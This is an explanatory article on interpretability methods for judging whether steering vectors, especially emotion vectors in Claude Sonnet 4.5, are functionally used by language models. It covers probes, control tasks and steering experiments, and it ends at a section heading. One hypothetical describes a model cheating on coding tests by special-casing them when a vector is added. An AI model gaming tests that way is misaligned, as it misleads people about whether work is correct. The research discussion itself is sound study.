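# How researchers judge whether a steering vector matters to a language model

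## What steering vectors are and what "functionally significant" can mean

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while it processes text, to change its behaviour. They usually derive the vector by comparing text in which some concept is present with text in which it is absent. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the old behaviour returns when they stop adding the vector. Such vectors exist for refusal, factual accuracy, personality traits and much else. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies vectors for desperation, calm and other emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An "emotion vector" is named for the emotion a character feels in the stories used to derive it, and the name does not imply that the model feels anything.

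If a model behaves differently after researchers add a vector, the model responds to that vector. This does not show whether the model relies on the same direction when nobody adds the vector, which is harder to determine. Here, a direction is functionally significant if the model's own computation uses it in the role its label suggests.

The current wave of work on steering vectors began in 2023. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Zou and colleagues proposed a wider programme called representation engineering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back further, to arithmetic on the internal codes of image generators and to a single "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a 2017 language model.

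### How activations pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step turns each list into a probability for every possible next token.

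What makes steering possible is the way the layers connect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each part of a layer as reading from a running list of numbers and adding its result back in:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

This running list is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A vector that a researcher adds after layer 20 therefore passes to layer 21 and beyond just as layer 20's own output does, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. Steering works because nothing in the sum marks which part came from outside the model, but this also makes its success hard to interpret.

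The same additive structure explains why researchers mostly study directions in the stream rather than single numbers. If someone rotated the whole space of activations and rotated every layer's weights to match, the model's outputs would stay the same. The 500th number would now hold something else, so it has no special status. A direction is a line in this space, specified by a vector, and researchers can measure how far an activation lies along it. The space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in big ones.

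### Why concepts might lie along directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The first hint of this came from older word-embedding models. In some of them, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction represented gender across different words.

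For the very last step of a transformer there is an argument that makes the idea less mysterious. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set out the usual formula. Write λ for the final activation and γ(y) for the fixed vector that belongs to a candidate next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. The logarithm of the odds of "joy" against "grief" is then

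λ · (γ(joy) − γ(grief)).

Adding m times a direction d to λ changes these log odds by m × d · (γ(joy) − γ(grief)). This change doesn't depend on the input, so a fixed vector multiplies the odds between two words by the same factor on every prompt. Doubling the vector doubles the shift in log odds.

This theory covers only the last layer, but researchers mostly steer in the middle of the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the clearest linear structure appears in intermediate layers, and that nobody has explained why. It also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. No counterexample can refute the weak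 version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those that are directions.

Ostermann and colleagues think steering can work despite this, since it needs only approximately linear structure where researchers intervene. That seems right for controlling a model, but it is less reassuring for researchers who want to know what the model itself uses, because steering can work well along a direction that only roughly matches the model's own structure. Bigelow and colleagues concede that it is "unclear precisely why activation steering methods work."

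### A worked example in two dimensions

The most common recipe is difference in means: take the average activation on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. Suppose a toy model has activations of just two numbers. Three texts about desperate characters give the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), whose average is (5, 2). Three texts without desperation give (1, −1), (2, −3) and (3, −2), whose average is (2, −2). The difference is

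(5, 2) − (2, −2) = (3, 4).

By Pythagoras this vector has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

A readout measures how far an activation lies along the direction, without changing the model. It is the dot product of the activation with (0.6, 0.8). The average desperate text scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 and the average other text scores −0.4, so the midpoint is 2.1. A new text with activation (3, −1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.0. This is below the midpoint, so a probe with its threshold there would classify the text as not desperate.

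Steering requires choosing a strength, which researchers often state as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length, as Sofroniew and colleagues do. If the typical length in the toy model is 4, a strength of 0.5 means adding a vector of length 2, which is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This moves the new text's activation from (3, −1) to (4.2, 0.6) and raises its readout from 1.0 to 3.0, past the halfway mark.

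The readout went up by exactly 2, the length of the added vector. This is arithmetic and would happen in any model, so evidence that the model has "become" anything has to come from what later layers do, not from a higher readout at the point of steering.

The example also shows how a label can be wrong. Suppose the first number tracks desperation and the second tracks short sentences, because the desperate characters in these stories happened to talk in short sentences. Difference in means mixes the two, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. Here it gives more weight to sentence length (0.8) than to desperation (0.6). A calm text in short sentences, with activation (2, 3), would get a readout of 3.6 and fall on the desperate side.

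### Five claims that "this direction matters" can express

When a paper reports that a direction matters to a model, the phrase can stand for any of the following:

1. Information: measuring activations along the direction reveals whether the concept is present.
2. Effect: adding the vector changes the model's behaviour.
3. Specificity: other vectors of the same length do not produce the same change.
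4. Ordinary use: the model's computation depends on the direction on inputs where nobody intervenes.
5. Labelled role: what the direction does in that computation is what its label names.

Researchers also call a direction sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, which shows that the direction can have an effect. They call it necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

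A direction that carries information but has no effect on the output is easy to construct. Suppose that every later layer of the toy model uses only one quantity from the stream, 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. For the new text, this quantity is 3.0 before steering. After steering it is 0.8 × 4.2 − 0.6 × 0.6, which is still 3.0. The steering vector is perpendicular to the only direction that the later layers use, so steering at any strength would have no effect. Yet the readout still separates desperate texts from the rest. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such directions "epiphenomenal", a term from philosophy, meaning that they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output.

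*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, makes the same distinction more finely. An internal state can carry information that is relevant to the system's goals and in a format that other parts of the system could easily use, even if the system never uses it. A successful linear readout is evidence about the information and its format, but not about whether the system uses it. In practice, the direction that best sorts examples also may not be the best one to add, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the read/write dissociation.

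Suppose a model usually writes honest code but sometimes cheats by special-casing the tests. Researchers add a desperation vector, and the share of runs with cheating rises from 5% to 30%. When they instead add a vector of the same length for the concept "maritime law", the share also rises to 30%. The desperation vector changes the model's behavior, but not because it represents desperation. Perhaps honest coding takes a long series of easily disrupted steps, and any large enough disturbance makes the model fall back on cheating.

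A steering vector can have a specific effect that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text. Suppose that a component late in the toy model switches on only when the readout exceeds 10, and that on ordinary text the readout stays between −2 and 6. Adding a vector of length 12 along the direction raises the readout on the new text from 1 to 13 and switches the component on. Vectors of length 12 that point elsewhere do not. The effect is strong and no comparison vector reproduces it, yet the component never switches on for ordinary text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) make the general point that a vector can change behaviour, and do so specifically, without acting as a state that the model computes from.

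An invented example illustrates their test for such a state. A model is keeping a running total of 7, and researchers change the internal value to 9. If later steps use the edited value as the total, the model should answer 11 when the next instruction is "add 2" and 7 when it is "subtract 2". A vector that merely pushes the model towards saying "11" would produce 11 both times.

The remaining case is a direction that the model uses but researchers have mislabeled. Suppose researchers find a direction from stories about desperate people, but on everyday inputs the model uses it to keep track of deadlines. Removing it makes the model worse at handling time limits. Nearly all the desperate characters were in a hurry, so the label seemed natural. But the readout is high for a cheerful user with a train to catch at five and low for a refugee in the sixth year of waiting for a decision. The direction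 matters to the model, but it would be misleading as a measure of desperation.

The items on this list don't strictly build on one another. A model may always rely on a direction yet show no effect when researchers add more of it, because the relevant component is already fully active on the inputs they test. If a model represents a concept as a circle, as some models do with the days of the week, several different vectors can each shift its behaviour around that circle. A vector could then fail a specificity test because of the shape of the representation, even if the model uses the concept.

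### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what it takes for part of a system to represent something rather than merely vary with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned widely shared answers into tests for language models. Harding counts a pattern of activations as representing a property if it carries information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform a task (Use), and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property on some input (Misrepresentation). These criteria apply to components of the system, so they don't address whether the system as a whole experiences anything.

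Information corresponds to the first of the five claims. Harding measures it by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe that predicts Z from h gives a lower bound on this quantity, because the probe's average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is never below H(Z | h). If a property is present half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on fresh examples shows that h carries at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about the property.

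The use criterion is more demanding, and it mainly concerns whether the model ordinarily uses the information. Researchers test this by destroying the information and checking whether the model gets worse at the task. Harding sets two conditions on the intervention. First, it must make the property harder to decode by every method the later layers might plausibly use. Nobody knows which method the model actually uses, so researchers have to use a range of successful probes as a substitute. Second, the intervention must leave information about other properties roughly intact, because one activation carries information about many properties and a clumsy edit damages several.

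This second condition makes the criterion partly a test of specificity, and the toy example shows how hard it is to meet. Steering moved the activation from (3, −1) to (4.2, 0.6). This did not affect any property that later layers read along the perpendicular direction, where the value stayed at 3.0. But it did change any property that they read from the first number alone, which rose from 3 to 4.2. An intervention along one direction disturbs every property whose direction is not perpendicular to it, so Harding suggests comparing the side effects with those of random interventions of the same size.

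In the revised version of the paper, the output must also degrade "in an expected way", which begins to test whether the vector plays the role its label describes. An anonymous referee gave an example. A model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the result fits the hypothesis. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its performance on the task may have suffered, but the damage is unrelated to singular and plural. Similarly, if removing a desperation direction makes a model's spelling worse, the removal has damaged something, but probably not a representation of desperation.

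Misrepresentation is most directly relevant to the labelled role. Baker and colleagues use an example from vision to explain why information alone cannot account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries just as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so we can't call its state mistaken on the basis of information alone. We also have to say what the state stands for.

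Harding tests for this by correcting the suspected error. In a hypothetical example, BERT, an earlier language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher edits the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If the suspicion is right, the model should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. A comparable test for desperation might start with a user who writes "I'm desperate for a coffee" and gets a reply full of crisis hotlines. If the desperation readout is high, and lowering it to the level of ordinary small talk fixes the reply, that is some evidence for the label, because the model made the mistake we would expect if the label were correct.

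None of the criteria corresponds directly to effect, the claim that most steering papers start from. The closest thing in Harding's framework is an intervention that pushes the decoded property towards a chosen value while holding other properties steady. A proposed explanation then has to predict what changes downstream. Adding a steering vector is a rough version of this intervention, and it becomes rougher the more the vector changes other properties. Many demonstrations of steering include no measurement of those other changes.

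Harding offers the criteria as building blocks, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient, and treats the support an experiment gives as a matter of degree. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition but objects to tying representation to a particular task. It also argues that a misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may well be right for a general theory of representation, but the possibility of error is still useful for judging a steering vector, because it can distinguish a direction for desperation from a direction for deadlines when both predict the same behaviour on most inputs.

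Relativity to a task is also less of a drawback in this setting, because claims about directions are already relative to several other things. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature, the set of inputs, and whether it concerns how a representation is formed or how it is used. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a desperation direction" specifies only the model and the feature. To test it, a researcher would also need to know the layer, the inputs, and whether "has" means that a probe can find the direction or that the model would behave differently without it.

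## Readout studies: does the direction track the concept?

Sofroniew and colleagues take most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first check whether the readout along each emotion vector rises on text that involves the corresponding emotion. This tests the information claim, the first of the five.

### Building the 171 emotion vectors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as "A tenant receives an eviction notice", for a total of 205,200 stories. The team told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a man chews the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood as he carries his games console into a pawn shop. In a "calm"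 one, a man learns that his surprise party is off and goes back to his reports. The team read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that the emotion came across.

They then computed the vectors in four steps:

1. Run each story through the model and record the residual stream at each layer.
2. Average the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
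3. Average over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the average across all the emotions.
4. Remove from the result the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

Step 3 is a form of difference in means that compares desperate stories with other emotional stories, so whatever all emotional stories share cancels out. The topics also cancel out, because each topic appears equally often under every emotion.

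Step 4 deals with confounds, which are things that happen to differ between the sets of stories but have nothing to do with emotion. The team generated matter-of-fact dialogues between a person and an AI. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They kept enough of these components to account for 50% of the variance and subtracted each emotion vector's share of them:

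v′ = v − Σ (v · pₖ) pₖ

Here v is the emotion vector and each pₖ is one component, with length 1. In the earlier toy example, the vector was (3, 4), where the first number represented desperation and the second represented short sentences. Neutral dialogues also vary in sentence length, so suppose PCA on them finds the component (0, 1). The dot product of (3, 4) with this component is 4, and subtracting 4 × (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). The calm text in short sentences, whose activation is (2, 3), was misclassified with the old vector. Its readout is now 2, which equals the average for texts without desperation, while the desperate texts average 5, so it is classified correctly.

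This removes only confounds that vary in neutral text. Characters in the desperate stories are often running out of money, time or options, and neutral exchanges about code or geography contain little of that. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that some confounds remain, and they report that their qualitative findings hold without step 4.

### Checks on new text

The team ran the model over large public collections of documents and chats. The passages with the highest readouts illustrated the expected emotions. The team also passed each vector through the unembedding to see which next tokens it makes more likely. For the "desperate" vector, these include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

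A few striking passages can make a vector seem to track its concept more closely than it does. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, reproduced the method on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training, and measured readouts on 25 million tokens of ordinary text. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), the highest readout fell on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, 66% of the time. For "desperate" and "surprised", most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine scored highly on both.

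Hollowell nevertheless found that the vectors as a group distinguish emotional passages from ordinary text. Every vector's readout was at least one standard deviation higher on its own stories than on ordinary text, and the median gap was about two standard deviations. This gives some support for averaging a readout over a passage, but much less for interpreting the readout at a single token. Claude's vectors may be cleaner than Gemma's, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not publish a comparable count.

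Two of their other checks are harder for a vector to pass if it only responds to emotional vocabulary. In one, they wrote twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone who has been out of work for 18 months and just received an eviction notice. They took the readout at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally scored high. The "loving" vector was active on all twelve prompts, which they take as a sign that the model was about to write something caring.

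The other check changes only a number. A user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers vary the dose from safe to dangerous. Because the wording barely changes, a vector that tracked vocabulary would give nearly the same readout each time, but the emotion readouts changed with the dose. In a second version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" readout is higher for the larger one.

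Nobody in that conversation is expressing terror. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the readout on the user's message as the model's assessment of the situation. This interpretation comes close to an objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), which argues that the method cannot distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations that usually produce it. A direction for "few options left, under pressure" would score high on desperate stories, eviction notices and much else that people describe in emotional language.

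The shared topics address part of this objection. Calm and cheerful stories also involve eviction notices, so the "desperate" vector can't simply be detecting evictions. But the model that wrote the stories could add circumstances. The topic for the pawn-shop story is only that someone finds their grandmother's engagement ring there, but in the desperate version the man also has a bounced rent cheque, a disconnected phone and three projects due by Monday. None of these checks separates desperation from its usual causes. To do that, researchers would need stories in which identical circumstances leave one character desperate and another unmoved.

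### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). When Sofroniew and colleagues applied PCA to the 171 vectors, the first component accounted for about 27% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 14% and separated serene emotions from agitated or playful ones. Across the 45 emotions that had human ratings from an older study, the first component correlated with rated valence at r = 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at r = 0.66.

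The team calls this unsurprising and treats it as a sanity check, since even simple word embeddings might show the same pattern. Hollowell tested that on Gemma by skipping all the layers, averaging the embeddings of the stories' tokens, and then applying the usual recipe. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical directions. Much of the emotional map therefore comes from which words the stories contain, before the model has computed anything.

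The correlation for arousal, by contrast, rises from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31. It is also less stable, and its median fell to 0.43 when Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that the arousal correlation depends on which model wrote the stories. They tested two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories written by each. Valence was easy to recover, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal peaked at 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's stories but at only 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's.

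The result also depends on the layer. In Apertus-8B, the valence axis is absent until about halfway through the model, then emerges sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is strong early and collapses around layer 18 of 42. A researcher who looked only at layer 20 would conclude that Apertus-8B has the axis and Gemma-4-E4B does not.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used a different method, based on the distances between activations, and found a similar arrangement in three other open models. This is decent evidence that language models carry organised information about emotions, but not that they use it.

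### Whose emotion the readout reflects

A high "desperate" readout while Claude writes a reply may not mean that the Assistant, the character Claude plays in conversation, is desperate. Several experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues count against this natural interpretation.

One study used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, such as a message from a user who has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotion-vector readouts at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). Readouts at the colon predicted those in the reply better (r = 0.87) than readouts at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The vectors seem to switch from tracking the user's emotion to tracking the tone of the coming reply before the model writes its first word.

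The same thing happens with people who are only mentioned. The team wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When the text later refers back to one of them, the readout for that person's emotion rises in the later layers, while the readout for the other person's emotion stays low. Negation also takes several layers to register. "Not feeling happy" raises the "happy" readout in early layers, but it drops to nearly zero by the late layers.

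The researchers looked for emotion vectors specific to the Assistant by generating dialogues in which the human and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the listener's. Both kinds of vector were much the same for the human and the AI, but speaker and listener vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. The model apparently distinguishes speaker from listener, and the team found no significant sign of a direction used only for the Assistant.

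The emotion vectors are therefore local, meaning that they track whichever emotion matters for the upcoming text, no matter whose it is. If a user asked Claude to continue a novel about a desperate gambler, we should expect a high "desperate" readout during the gambler's monologue and a low one when the user then asks for a spelling check.

A lasting state could still exist in another form. Attention lets a transformer read the stored results of earlier tokens (the KV cache), so it could retrieve an emotion whenever it became relevant without keeping it active in between. Sofroniew and colleagues leave this possibility open. A readout at one token, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether the Assistant has an emotional state.

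### The failed probe for a lasting state

The team also searched for a lasting state directly. They assembled dialogues in which a preamble gives a character's emotion, and varied how that emotion related to what the character then said. On activations from the character's turns, they trained a logistic regression classifier, a probe that learns a set of weights for each emotion, to pick the right one out of 15. Guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time. On the 10% of the data that they held out for testing, the accuracy was:

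| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion openly | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers concluded that the probe may have overfitted, learning quirks of its training data instead of a general representation, even though these numbers look like strong evidence that the model represents hidden feelings. When they ran the probe over natural documents, the readouts were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readouts had little discernible emotional content.

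Researchers normally hold out test data to catch overfitting, but this failed here because the held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues. Any quirk that accompanied a label in one set also accompanied it in the other. The quirk might be sentence length, as in the toy example. If the model that wrote the dialogues gave secretly angry characters shorter sentences, a probe could pass the test by detecting short sentences.

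The neutral-topic result fits this explanation. In the other four scenarios, a model wrote the character's words after being told the emotion, so the wording could contain traces of it. For the neutral topics, the researchers took existing dialogues and generated only the preamble, so the character's words could not contain such traces. Accuracy was roughly half as high, at 38.6%. The remaining accuracy might come from the preamble, which names the emotion and which attention can carry forward to later tokens. The model may also represent an emotion more weakly when it has no bearing on the conversation, and these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

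In a related experiment, the team also used natural text to correct a label. They took dialogues in which a character hides an emotion and computed difference-in-means vectors for the hidden emotion, hoping to find an internal state that the character does not express. In ordinary documents, the "anger" vector scored highest on passages where people insisted that they were not angry, or that everything was okay, in situations where they might well be angry. The researchers renamed these "emotion deflection" vectors because they mostly tracked the act of hiding a feeling rather than the feeling named in the training labels.

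### Control tasks

The worry that a probe's accuracy may say more about the probe than about the model is older than emotion vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a task with meaningless answers. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word a fixed random label. "Table" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. Nothing about language corresponds to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which number. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

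selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on what the model represents. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, helps separate the two. A probe that scores 90% on parts of speech and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. One that scores 88% and 50% has a selectivity of 38 points, so it is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

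*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but argues that the control task is a poor stand-in for language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

Researchers now tend to choose controls that test for the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activation patching with a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where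 chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

A similar control for the failed emotion probe could assign each dialogue topic a random emotion and train the same classifier on those labels. A high score would show that the classifier can succeed by recognising topics. This control would not have caught every problem, because a probe can have high selectivity and still track the wrong thing. In the short-sentence example, the probe would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Its selectivity would therefore be high, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the target property. Random labels show whether a probe can memorise, but researchers need text from a different source to check whether it learned the intended concept. The story-based vectors passed that test, which the emotion probe failed.

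### A readable direction that did not predict choices

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues computed eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models from labelled texts. They then trained probes to tell positive tweets from negative ones using only the eight emotion readouts. The probes were right 88.7% of the time on the smaller model and 90.7% on the larger. Khan and colleagues point out that this accuracy measures what a probe can recover, not how Qwen itself classifies a tweet.

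In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett went further and compared a readout with the model's choices. They studied the realisation effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people who are losing tend to take more risk while the loss is still "on paper" and less once they have settled it. They wrote matched pairs of prompts that differ in whether a gain or loss is still open. From 756 pairs, they computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

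The readout generalised to 756 new pairs, where the prompt with the settled outcome had the higher readout 91.1% of the time. On 28 pairs written by a different model, the figure was 92.9%. The signal was weakest on the 324 pairs that asked the model to make a choice, which is where it would have had to influence behaviour. On those pairs the figure was 80.6%, and the average gap between the two prompts' readouts was only a third as large.

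Each of those prompts asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. A rise of one standard deviation in the readout went with an 84-franc larger wager. But the prompts also differed in subject and in the sums at stake. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for such differences, the figure fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

Comparing the two prompts within each pair is a stricter test, because it removes whatever they share. If the model used this direction to decide how much to risk, pairs with a bigger gap in readout should tend to show a bigger gap in choices. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.001 for risk levels and 0.072 for wagers, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in wagers.

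They then added the direction to the model's activations at strengths of −50, +50, +75, +100 and +150. The median change in both wager and risk level was zero at every strength. The average wager rose slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "still open".

Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering can't explain this, because even weak steering in opposite directions should have moved the choices in opposite directions. That argument is unconvincing because steering too weak to have any effect would leave only noise in both directions, which is roughly what they observed. The strengths may have been low. If the readouts use the same unit-length vector as the steering, the natural gap between the two prompts in a choice pair is about 137. A strength of 50 is then just over a third of the gap, and only the strongest setting exceeds it.

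Their positive control, a test in which steering ought to work if it works at all, was also weak. They asked the model directly whether each scenario was realised or still on paper. Steering at +100 raised the share of "realised" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Without steering, the model was right only 52% of the time, although the readout ranked four in five of the same pairs correctly. The figures are only a rough guide because some prompts in this test accidentally contained the instructions twice. Still, if steering barely changes the answer to a direct question about the concept, we can infer little about how the model chooses wagers from steering's failure to change them.

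The result is also limited because the researchers steered only one small model, at one layer and only at the final token. The task required answers of exactly two whole numbers, but at a strength of −50, 222 of the 648 responses did not fit that format. If steering mainly affected the responses that it also garbled, the effect would be missing from the analysis.

The within-pair correlations are better evidence that this direction doesn't influence risk choices, because they don't depend on the strength or position of any intervention. But they also come only from layer 18, and results can vary greatly by layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion readouts correlated with the model's task preferences about equally well across layers, but steering strongly affected those preferences only in the middle layers.

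## Addition experiments: does adding the direction change behaviour?

Sofroniew and colleagues got the result about task preferences from one of several experiments in which they added emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and recorded what changed. These experiments test for effect, the second of the five claims. If the behaviour changes, adding the direction is sufficient for that change, at that strength and in that setting. A single changed output is weak evidence of anything more, because adding almost any direction at a high enough strength will change something. A pattern across several strengths, both signs and many vectors can be much more informative.

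### Preferences between activities

The team wrote 64 activities, some appealing, some dull and some harmful. For all 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model whether it would prefer activity (A) or (B). They started its answer with an opening bracket and compared the scores it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where a rating depends on whom a player beats. "Be trusted with something important to someone" had a rating of 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

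Next they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took emotion readouts on the tokens describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" readout correlated with the Elo rating at r = 0.71 and the "hostile" readout at r = −0.74.

Up to this point nobody had intervened on the model. For the steering experiment, the team split the activities into two equal groups and added a vector only on the tokens of one group, across the middle layers, at strength 0.5. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that is d points ahead of its rival wins with probability

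1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An option that previously won half its contests against a rival would therefore win 77% of them after gaining 212 points and 15% after losing 303.

The team repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Adding a vector tended to raise the ratings if its readout correlated with stronger preferences, and to lower them if its readout correlated with weaker ones. Across the vectors, the correlation between the readout's relationship to preference and the vector's effect on the ratings was 0.85.

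This agreement between readout and steering is better evidence than either alone. The readout correlations came from an unsteered model answering a different question, yet they predicted which way each vector would push the model's choices and roughly how far. Readouts do not always predict the effects of steering. In Gemma, for example, the direction for settled and unsettled losses was easy to read but had almost no effect on wagers.

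The experiment is good evidence about valence but much weaker evidence about particular emotions such as bliss or hostility. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude rate the valence of all 171 emotions, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how closely each emotion's readout tracked preference. If the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, a single pleasant–unpleasant axis that affects choices could explain the results for all 35 vectors, so those results should not be counted as 35 separate confirmations.

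Readout and steering can also both work along a direction quite different from the one the model uses. Suppose a toy model's preferences depend only on the first of two numbers, so the direction it uses is (1, 0). Researchers have found the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees away. If the two numbers tend to rise together on ordinary text, a readout along the researchers' direction will predict preferences well. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) raises the first number by 1.2, so steering changes the preferences too.

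A vector added on the tokens of an activity can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries its influence to the position where the model chooses a letter. Steering in late layers leaves few chances for that, so its failure there is unsurprising. The weak effect in early layers is more surprising, because a vector added early normally stays in the residual stream through later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may read the valence of each option. Another possibility is that the early-layer vectors capture the emotional tone of individual words, and that the model does not use this tone to make its choice.

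### Did the model still understand the options?

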